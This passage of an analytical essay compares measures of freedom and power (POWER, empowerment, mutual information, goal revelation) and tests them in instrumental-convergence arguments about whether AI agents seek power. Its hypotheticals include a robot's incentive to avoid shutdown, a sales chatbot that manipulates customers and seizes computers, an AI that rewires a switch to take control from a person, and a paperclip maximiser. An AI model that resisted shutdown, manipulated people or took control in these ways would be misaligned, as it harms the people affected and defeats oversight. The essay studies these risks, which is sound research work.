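| Dark, white or red; the person picks the colour | 3 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| Dark, white or red; chance picks the colour | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.646 |

A finer description never lowers mutual information, and raises it only if the added detail reveals more about the agent's strategy. Causal measures therefore have an advantage over a list of possible outcomes, because recording details that the agent doesn't affect can't inflate them. (POWER falls slightly in the last row because the average of two random rewards is rarely very high.) But the person with the three-way switch can choose between white and red, and none of these formulas measures whether that choice matters.

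### Who decides which differences matter

Rommeswinkel leaves the decision to the policy maker, who sorts the outcomes into groups for each player and treats all outcomes in a group as the same for that player. In the Montgomery example, suppose drivers pass everybody by, half of the passengers set out on foot immediately, and the other half wait for the bus before walking and arrive late. The passenger's role has 1 bit of freedom if the policy maker thinks the delay matters, and none if the policy maker considers it negligible.

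A policy maker might also put all the driver's outcomes in one group. By this measure, the driver then has no freedom, although he decides whether a passenger goes to jail. Rommeswinkel treats these groupings as moral judgements that somebody must make before using the measure. He cites Sugden's argument that any measure of freedom depends on how we divide up the outcomes.

Basteck and Lojkine derive the grouping from preferences instead. They treat two outcomes as the same if the agent would be indifferent between them under every preference it might have. They apply this to an example that Pattanaik and Xu themselves raised against counting, in which a traveller who can already take a blue car gets the option of a red one. The two cars count as two options if at least one of the traveller's possible preferences depends on the colour, and as one option otherwise.

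This rule doesn't require a moral judgement about cars, but it does require someone to decide which preferences are possible. If we allow every conceivable preference, every difference between outcomes counts. The rule also treats a slight preference the same as a matter of life and death. Neri and Rommeswinkel avoid this by adding weights to their formula for influence, though the experimenter has to choose them. The weights can reduce the value of choosing between similar outcomes, such as seeing the same film in theatre 1 or theatre 2.

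Moral judgements and possible preferences can give different answers about which outcomes count as a person's own. For example, a busybody may care which curtains his neighbours hang. Basteck and Lojkine's rule counts those curtains among his relevant outcomes, so being able to choose them would add to his freedom. Rommeswinkel's policy maker could decide that the curtains are none of the busybody's business. That seems the better answer if we want to know how much control he should have, but to predict what he will try to control, we need to know what he cares about.

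### Counting physical actions

The philosopher Ian Carter tried to avoid both kinds of judgement by measuring freedom as a physical quantity. Cote describes how he went about it. Carter started from a ratio proposed by Hillel Steiner,

$$\frac{F}{F+U},$$

where $F$ is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing and $U$ is the number that somebody does prevent. A person who could perform 30 actions, and whom others prevent from performing 10 more, would have a freedom of 0.75.

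Actions are hard to count because we can describe the same event in indefinitely many ways. A driver who puts an arm out of the window also signals a turn, and perhaps annoys a passenger by letting in the cold. If each description counted as a separate action, both numbers in the ratio would be arbitrary. Carter therefore adopted Donald Davidson's view that the driver has performed only one action, a bodily movement, which we can describe in several ways.

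Another problem is that two people may be able to make the same movements with very different results. One person's clap makes a noise, while another's sets off an avalanche. Carter therefore weighted each movement by the amount of space and time that its foreseeable effects take up. Where the effects of two movements overlap, he counted the shared part only once, so firing a gun with the left hand adds little for someone who can already fire it with the right. He also divided space and time into small cells, because otherwise there would be infinitely many slightly different movements.

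Cote asks why Carter still needed to count actions after introducing these weights, when he could have measured the whole region of space and time that a person and the effects of their actions could occupy. Cote also points out that the method would be hard to apply to a particular freedom, such as freedom of speech. Someone would have to list every possible utterance, identify the movements that produce it, and estimate how much space and time its consequences take up.

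The size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it matters. White and red light fill the same room, so the overlap rule gives the second colour very little weight. But a photographer can develop prints there under red light, while white light would ruin the paper. Carter hoped overlap would reflect how varied a person's options are, but Cote argues that the approach fails to explain the link between variety and freedom.

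Carter's method also does not distinguish an agent's own outcomes from other people's. The larger the area the avalanche covers, the more freedom the clap counts for, even if the avalanche buries a village. An observer could apply the method to an AI without knowing its goals, but the result would combine the AI's freedom with its power over everyone else.

### A blog that nobody reads

To compute Turner's POWER, somebody must similarly decide how to divide the world into states. A forum user called Ofer objected that the results depend on arbitrary choices at this step. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and we include the blog in the description of the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, because the blog entries differ. The diagram of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If the rewards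 are independent random draws from the same distribution, POWER depends only on the shape of the tree ahead, so every state has the same POWER.

A robot with two moves is enough to show the effect. A program on a remote computer first decides whether to leave the robot's motor on or switch it off permanently. It then sends the command "kitchen" or "garage", which moves the wheels only if the motor is on. The possible final states are kitchen, garage and motor off, with independent uniform rewards. Leaving the motor on gives a POWER of 2/3, while switching it off gives 1/2, and leaving it on is better for two-thirds of goals.

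Now suppose that a log file records each command, even when the motor is off. "Motor off, kitchen command logged" and "motor off, garage command logged" are then different states. POWER is 2/3 whether the motor is on or off, and leaving it on is better for only half of all goals, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears even though nobody reads the log.

Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that the observer isn't free to redraw the diagram. The states depend on what information the designers give the agent about its situation, which actions they let it take, and how the environment responds. According to Turner, saying that the single "game over" state in Pac-Man is really five googolplex different states is a claim about what the agent receives as input, and it is false. If it were true, rewards could depend on the differences between those states, and most goals really would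 favour running into the ghost.

One commenter on the same essay, posted as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, objected that Turner had only moved the arbitrary choice to the design of the inputs. The commenter argued that designers could describe Pac-Man with just three states, such as "start", "caught by the ghost" and "live happily ever after", and avoiding the ghost would then lead to no more final states than being caught. But the commenter also thought practical needs would rule out the extremes, because an agent with too few states plays badly and one with too many is hard to work with. Turner answered that he did not need a single correct description. To predict what a system will do, he said, we should consider the designs people might actually use and work out the results for each.

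Ofer conceded that the objection fails wherever an agent can lose its ability to affect the state. If the log file stopped when the motor did, "motor off" would be one state again. But some systems resemble the student with the blog. A chatbot's input, for example, may contain the whole conversation so far, including everything the chatbot has written. Turner accepted that POWER is then the same in every state, as long as nothing can end the conversation early, and concluded that no instrumental goals are convergent for such an agent.

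Ofer's example was a sales chatbot whose reward is the money customers pay. It might earn the most reward by manipulating a customer and taking control of other computers. Turner replied that this was one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Ofer answered that we should give more weight to reward functions with short descriptions, rather than treat them all as equally likely.

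Ofer seems right that the weights matter, and choosing different weights also fixes the robot example. If every goal we consider possible ignores the log file, the two "motor off" states always have the same reward. Switching the motor off then gives a POWER of 1/2 again, and leaving it on is better for two goals in three. The two states also count as one relevant outcome under Basteck and Lojkine's definition. So deciding which goals are possible is largely the same as deciding which states count as different.

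Turner's later warning that a trained system need not adopt its reward as its goal also weakens his reply. The design of the inputs determines which differences a reward can depend on. If the system acquires some other goal in training, we can't tell from its inputs which of those differences matter to that goal.

Causal measures have the same problem. Here are the figures for the robot just before it sends its second command:

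| | Motor on | Motor off |
|---|---|---|
| POWER without the log | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| POWER with the log | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Empowerment without the log (bits) | 1 | 0 |
| Empowerment with the log (bits) | 1 | 1 |

The log gives the program 1 bit of control even when the motor is off, because the choice of command causes the log entry. If an agent has $m$ possible actions at each of $T$ steps and a log records every action it takes, its empowerment over the final state is $T\log_2 m$ bits, whatever state it starts in. The randomly chosen colour did not affect mutual information because the person had no influence on the colour, but an agent fully controls a record of its own actions. Rommeswinkel's policy maker could exclude the log from the robot's relevant outcomes, but this solves the problem in the same way as assuming that the robot's goals ignore the log.

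### When everything is the agent's business

For people, we usually know roughly which outcomes count as their own. Economists commonly assume that a consumer cares about the goods she receives but not about those that strangers receive. Her freedom can then grow without giving her influence over anyone else. Neri and Rommeswinkel assign outcomes to each player separately because, with one shared set of outcomes, they could not use their formulas to distinguish freedom from power over others.

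An AI's goals need not be limited in this way. Suppose a person's switch controls the lamp in their room, and an AI's switch controls a fan that cools its computers. The person cares only about the lamp and uses both switch positions equally often. The AI could rewire the system so that it controls both the lamp and the fan, leaving the person's switch disconnected. An AI with limited goals cares only about the fan, while one with world-wide goals may care about every combination of lamp and fan.

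In the following table, control means empowerment, and POWER assumes independent uniform rewards for the AI's relevant outcomes.

| AI's goals | Who controls the lamp | AI's control over its own outcomes (bits) | AI's POWER | AI's control over the person's outcome (bits) | Person's control over the lamp (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Person | 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 1 |
| Limited | AI | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |
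| World-wide | Person | 1 | 0.617 | 0 | 1 |
| World-wide | AI | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The AI with limited goals gains nothing by taking over the lamp, so even a small penalty or risk would be enough reason for it to leave the person's switch alone. For the AI with world-wide goals, the takeover doubles its control and raises its POWER from 0.617 to 0.8. The person loses 1 bit of control, which the AI gains as part of its own freedom.

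For such an agent, all power over others is also freedom. But some of its freedom may not be power over others, because the AI could also gain freedom by controlling things that nobody else cares about, such as the arrangement of dust on the moon. The two coincide if everything that matters to the AI also matters to other people.

Basteck and Lojkine call an agent *non-bossy* if it can't change anyone else's outcome without changing its own, and *non-autarkic* if it can't change its own outcome without changing someone else's. They prove that if both conditions hold, the agent's menu for itself is the same size as its menu for all the others together. For example, both conditions hold in a vote on a single issue that matters to everyone, because a voter can change anyone's outcome only by changing everyone's.

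An agent that cares about every feature of the world is non-bossy, because any change to another agent's outcome also changes its own. After the takeover, the AI with limited goals is bossy, since it can switch the person's lamp without affecting the fan. The AI with world-wide goals can do the same things to the person but counts as non-bossy. Non-bossiness limits an agent's power over others to the size of its own freedom, which protects people only if that freedom covers a small part of the world.

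An evaluator could decide that only the fan is the AI's own business, whatever the AI wants. Control of the lamp would then count as power over the person, and the measure would show no gain in freedom from the takeover. This would be a reasonable way to define what the AI is entitled to control, but it wouldn't be grounds for predicting that the AI will leave the lamp alone, because the AI's reason for taking over the lamp comes from its own goals.

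Limited goals reduce an AI's reason to take over, but don't always remove it. Suppose the lamp and the fan share a fuse, and the fan stops if both are on. The fan then runs only if the AI's switch is on and the person's lamp is off, so the person can veto it. If the AI can't see the person's switch, it has only 0.32 bits of control over the fan and a POWER of 0.583. Taking over the lamp would raise these to 1 bit and 0.667. A second fuse would raise them by the same amount and leave the person in control of the lamp. But it wouldn't be enough for the AI with world-wide goals, which also cares about the lamp and still wouldn't control it.

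A goal can also cover the whole world while ignoring most of what happens there. If an AI wants only as many paperclips as possible, its relevant outcome is the number of paperclips, not whether anyone's lamp is lit. Controlling people then adds to its freedom only where their choices affect that number, which is almost everywhere, because people use metal, energy and land that could go into making paperclips. This AI is in the same position as the one that shares a fuse with the person, except that nobody can give it a separate supply of everything people use.

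## Putting a causal measure into the convergence argument

An argument that AI agents tend to seek power needs a measure of power that most agents would want to increase. Turner and colleagues used POWER, and Tarsney used sets of lotteries. We can test whether a causal measure would work as well by substituting empowerment or mutual information and checking which agents still choose more of it. The numbers below are new calculations from the published definitions, except those credited to a named paper.

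### When every choice succeeds

Take the robot in a hall again, with $n$ rooms of independent uniform value that it can be sure of entering.

| Rooms | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.990 |
| 200 | 7.64 | 0.995 |

The option count $n$, empowerment $\log_2 n$ and POWER $n/(n+1)$ all rise with the number of rooms, so they rank any two halls in the same order. The larger hall is also more likely to contain the agent's favourite room. In this setting, replacing the option count with a causal measure does not change any prediction about which hall an agent will choose.

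The choice of measure does change predictions about what the agent would give up for more options. Doubling the number of rooms always adds one bit, whether the agent starts with one room or a hundred. But going from 100 rooms to 200 adds so little POWER that a 1 per cent risk of ending up with nothing would outweigh it. An observer who treated bits as the strength of a motive would expect the agent to take far more risks than it would.

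The two kinds of measure agree again at the top of the scale. If $N$ outcomes matter to an agent, its empowerment over them is at most $\log_2 N$ bits. It reaches that maximum only if the agent can bring about each outcome with certainty, which is Tarsney's absolute power. His most confident prediction, that almost any agent would want absolute power, therefore holds for empowerment too.

Time complicates the comparison. Empowerment usually measures control over the state of the world after a fixed number of steps, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which it depends on whether that number is odd or even, however large the number is. They also compare two environments that each offer one reward early and another later, but the agent can collect both rewards in only one of them. The starting positions have the same empowerment for any number of steps, but different POWER. Turner and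 colleagues suggest that measuring control over the whole course of events might solve the problem.

### When control is unreliable

The measures also stop agreeing when choices can fail. Suppose a town will build a park, a library or a pool. In one job, an AI agent can choose the park or the library and is certain to get it. In another, it can ask for any of the three, and it gets the one it asked for with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

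With independent uniform values, the reliable job has a POWER of 2/3. In the unreliable job, the agent asks for its favourite. The best, middle and worst of three projects are worth 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on average, so its POWER is

$$0.8 \times \tfrac34 + 0.1 \times \tfrac12 + 0.1 \times \tfrac14 = 0.675.$$

POWER is slightly higher for the unreliable job, but empowerment is much lower. The reliable job gives 1 bit and the unreliable one gives

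$$\log_2 3 - \left(0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}\right) \approx 1.58 - 0.92 = 0.66 \text{ bits}.$$

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that mutual information combines the variety of achievable outcomes with the agent's control over them. A third project adds variety, but here the loss of control outweighs it.

We can also describe the unreliable job as one where the agent's request decides the matter with probability 0.7 and a fair draw among all three projects decides it otherwise. Changing that probability shows why the measures disagree:

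| Chance that the request decides | Probability of the requested project | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.014 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.58 |

An agent whose choice takes effect one time in ten receives a tenth of the possible gain in POWER. But its empowerment, measured in bits, is less than a hundredth of the maximum, because knowing its choice hardly helps to predict the outcome. Agents that maximise expected utility care about the average outcome, and unreliable control improves that average proportionally more than it increases empowerment. This is why agents with random goals need not maximise causal control.

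Most agents would still prefer the reliable job, even though the unreliable one has higher POWER. An agent whose favourite is the park or the library can have it for certain in the reliable job, so only agents that like the pool best could prefer the unreliable one. With independent uniform values, 8 in 27 agents prefer it, or about 30 per cent. The unreliable job has higher POWER because those agents gain more from it than the others lose. The same thing happens in the environment where Turner and colleagues found that gaining POWER is a detour. There, a position with a POWER of 3/4 is the better choice for only a third of goals, and one with a POWER of 2/3 is better for the rest.

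Empowerment happens to predict the majority's choice here, and POWER doesn't, but this is easy to reverse. Suppose the unreliable job offers three completely different projects, and each agent wants exactly one of the five projects, with equal probability. Three in five agents then take the unreliable job, although it gives them less control. If the projects' values are independent and uniform instead, the agents divide almost evenly, with 48.7 per cent choosing the unreliable job. Neither measure can predict the majority's choice without information about the agents' goals.

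Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, tested how often such measures disagree in less carefully chosen cases. They generated 1,000 groups of 50 positions, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, and set the probabilities at random. Each goal was to reach one particular outcome. They report a rank correlation of 0.58 between empowerment and a score based on the average chance of success, so the two put about four in five pairs of positions in the same order. They point out that the test favours agreement, because every outcome is a goal and so control over any outcome helps with some goal.

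### An optimiser with nothing left to reveal

Rommeswinkel's measure has a more basic problem in this argument, because it gives zero to any agent whose behaviour is certain. Suppose we know that an AI wants a pool and always takes the best action for getting one. Even if it takes over the town council, the building firms and the police, the mutual information between its strategy and the outcome is zero.

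Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reach the same result with directed information, a version of mutual information for agents that react to events as they unfold. An agent that pursues a known goal without randomness generates no directed information. To generate more, it would have to act at random, which they describe as the opposite of pursuing a goal. Directed information therefore gives the most capable optimiser the lowest possible score, so it can't support a claim that optimisers will try to raise it.

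Rommeswinkel built his measure for roles in institutions, but we need to compare positions that a single agent could occupy. We could adapt it in two obvious ways.

We could treat the agent's goal as unknown, as Turner does. We draw a goal at random, let the agent pursue it as well as it can, and calculate the mutual information between its strategy and the outcome. If the agent can bring about any of $n$ outcomes with certainty and is equally likely to prefer each one, the result is $\log_2 n$ bits, so the optimiser is no longer powerless by this measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a closely related quantity they call goal revelation, which is the mutual information between an agent's goal and the course of events. When no goal leads the agent to act at random, goal revelation equals the directed information.

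Alternatively, we could use empowerment, which doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a property of the state, the environment and the available actions, and the mutual information under an agent's actual behaviour as only a lower bound on it. The optimiser's empowerment therefore rises when it takes over the town. Taking the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions also avoids a problem with choosing evenly among them, as *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) illustrates. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect and the other has a different effect, choosing evenly gives only about 0.08 bits of mutual information, but the agent can choose between two results, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

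### What each repair gives up

A small change to the town example creates a problem for both repairs. An agent can campaign for the park or for the library. Either campaign succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise produces one of the other two projects, with equal probability. The agent then gets a third option, persuading the town to draw lots among the park, the library and the pool. An agent that cares only about the pool would benefit from this option, because it raises the pool's probability from 0.1 to 1/3. If agents' values for the three projects are independent and uniformly distributed, one agent in six would choose to draw lots. The others can ignore the option, so having it makes no agent worse off.

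| Measure | Two campaigns | Two campaigns or drawing lots |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.617 | 0.626 |
| Mutual information, known goal (bits) | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information, random goal (bits) | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.447 | 0.447 |

Drawing goals at random makes the new option count as a loss of control. The agents that draw lots leave the outcome to chance, so we can now infer less from an agent's strategy about which project the town will build. The same problem arose with the popular pie, a welcome addition to the menu that lowered the measure because of how people used it. That required customers to have similar tastes, but here the measure falls even though the agents' tastes are as varied as possible.

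This repair also needs a probability distribution over goals, which Rommeswinkel's measure doesn't need. If we have to make assumptions about goals anyway, we might as well calculate how well agents with those goals could do, as POWER does.

Empowerment can be calculated without such a distribution, but adding the new option doesn't change it, because an agent trying to create as much information as possible would never draw lots. Empowerment is calculated as if an agent used its actions in the most informative way, and agents with goals have no reason to do that.

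Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how large the difference can become. A robot can set up a room for a person in one of two ways. In the first, at each of three steps, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing, but the switches don't affect any of the person's four possible goals. There are $8^3 = 512$ possible courses of events, so empowerment is 9 bits. In the second, the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 courses of events and only 3.70 bits. The second setup is better whatever the person wants, but the first has higher empowerment, and adding more useless switches can make that gap arbitrarily large.

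Measuring only control over outcomes that matter would remove the switches, but somebody would then have to say which outcomes those are. Even if every outcome matters, goal revelation can be high when nobody gets what they want. In another example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person wants one of two outcomes and gets it with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the same failure occurs whichever outcome the person wanted. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the connections so that each request produces the other outcome, the person never succeeds, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer can work out the goal just as well.

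A capable AI that noticed the swap would make the opposite request, so this example is a weak objection to using information to predict what optimisers do. It is a much stronger objection to using information to judge how well a system serves people, because people often don't know how a system works and may keep making a request that no longer does what they intend.

### Predicting an agent and judging a loss

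These examples suggest that we need different measures for predicting what an AI will pursue and for judging what people would lose. To predict an agent's choice, we have to compare the expected utility it could get from each position. POWER averages that utility over possible goals, so it can indicate how much such agents would give up on average. The average may be misleading about which position most of them will choose, so we also have to count how many goals favour each one.

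Someone who judges institutions can value reliability for its own sake, even if the people concerned would sometimes gamble. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build on a measure by Heitzig and Potham that allows for this. For each possible goal $g$, it takes the probability $C_g$ that a person would attain the goal if they pursued it. It then ranks positions by

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where a larger exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require $\zeta$ to be greater than 1.

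For someone who wants exactly one of the three projects, the reliable job has success probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, and the unreliable one has 0.8 for each. With $\zeta = 1$, the sums are 2 and 2.4, so the unreliable job ranks higher. With $\zeta = 2$, they are 2 and 1.92, so the reliable job ranks higher. The ranking reverses at about $\zeta = 1.8$. The person's behaviour doesn't determine the right exponent, because the exponent expresses how the evaluator compares dependable access to a few goals with uncertain access to more.

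Causal control can matter to an evaluator for a similar reason. Rommeswinkel's policy maker may think that people should decide certain things for themselves, even if chance or a kind official would give them equally good results. Showing that an optimiser wouldn't give anything up for control doesn't refute that judgement. There is also some practical evidence that people's empowerment is worth tracking. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained to minimise a human player's empowerment became adversarial and agents trained to maximise it became helpful.

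To monitor deployed systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a test that uses records of what users wanted and what they got. Let $p$ be the share of sessions that satisfy the user's actual goal, and $q$ the chance that a session satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. If all goals on the list are equally common, goal revelation is at least

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

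Suppose there are ten possible goals and an average session satisfies two of them, so $q = 0.2$. If users succeed in 70 per cent of sessions, the bound is 0.84 bits. If an update reduces their success to 50 per cent, the bound falls to 0.32 bits, which would alert an inspector to the loss. But the bound is also 0.32 bits for an assistant that never gives users what they want and always satisfies two other goals instead. The inspector would therefore also need to check that the success rate $p$ is above $q$. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the bound as a measurement and warn against using it as a training signal.

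### What a theorem about control would have to prove

Tarsney's definitions can serve as a template for a convergence theorem about empowerment. Under such a theorem, an agent with a random goal would be more likely to choose whichever of two positions has more empowerment, and equally likely to choose either if their empowerment is equal. The theorem would have to hold for every distribution of goals that meets Tarsney's three conditions.

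No such theorem can be true, because empowerment ranks every pair of positions and Tarsney's proof rules out any complete ranking. A simpler counterexample is the option to draw lots, which leaves empowerment unchanged. But by Tarsney's result on larger sets of lotteries, agents are more likely to choose the position that includes this option under every permitted distribution.

A true theorem would have to cover fewer positions or assume more about goals. For example, suppose an agent can ask for any of $n$ outcomes, its request decides the matter with probability $\lambda$, and a fair draw among the same outcomes decides it otherwise. The position is then worth

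$$\lambda \times (\text{best utility}) + (1-\lambda) \times (\text{average utility}).$$

Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others wants a larger $\lambda$, and empowerment also rises with $\lambda$. So within this narrow family of positions, all such agents seek more causal control. The one-line proof depends on failures being evenly spread over the outcomes. If an AI's plans failed because people resisted them, the failures would probably favour the outcomes those people wanted, and those people might change their behaviour as the AI gained control.

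No published convergence theorem for causal control seems to go further. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, most existing power-seeking theorems build on the model by Turner and colleagues, which concerns options and average reward. The one exception it names is a theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares about resources. Turner considered empowerment but thought POWER seemed the better measure of an agent's power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have announced a second paper on what behaviour their quantities would encourage in a system that maximised them. That paper concerns systems built to pursue control, whereas a convergence theorem has to explain why agents built for other purposes would pursue it.

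The nearest result comes from research on training. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies agents that practise a varied set of skills before being given a task, by maximising a form of mutual information. The skills learned this way are not optimal for every possible reward, but the mix of skills is the best starting point if an opponent will choose the hardest reward to adapt to, given certain assumptions about how the agent adapts. This links information to unknown goals, though only for an agent that doesn't yet have a goal. It gives a designer a reason to train for control, and it could also apply to an agent that expects its own goals to change unpredictably.

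Thorstad's distinction between what is useful and what an agent will pursue would also apply to control, so even a theorem proving that control is useful wouldn't show that an AI would take it from people.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do prove a connection in the other direction. Suppose an agent has $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which can be satisfied together, and fails with probability $e$ on average, where $e$ is no higher than it would be for random guessing. Its empowerment must then be at least

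$$\log_2 N - H_2(e) - e\log_2(N-1),$$

where $H_2(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. The reason is that an observer could usually infer the agent's goal from the result, and the result can carry that information only if the agent's actions influenced it.

For the unreliable job, with $N = 3$ and $e = 0.2$, the formula gives 0.66 bits, exactly the agent's empowerment. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of achieving whichever of 100 incompatible goals it had would need at least 5.5 bits. An agent therefore needs causal control to be able to serve many different goals, though it needn't seek as much of it as possible. If an evaluator could establish that an AI had less than 5.5 bits of control over the relevant outcomes, they could rule out that degree of power without knowing what the AI wanted. They could not conclude from a higher figure that the AI had that much power, since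 all the extra bits might come from useless switches.
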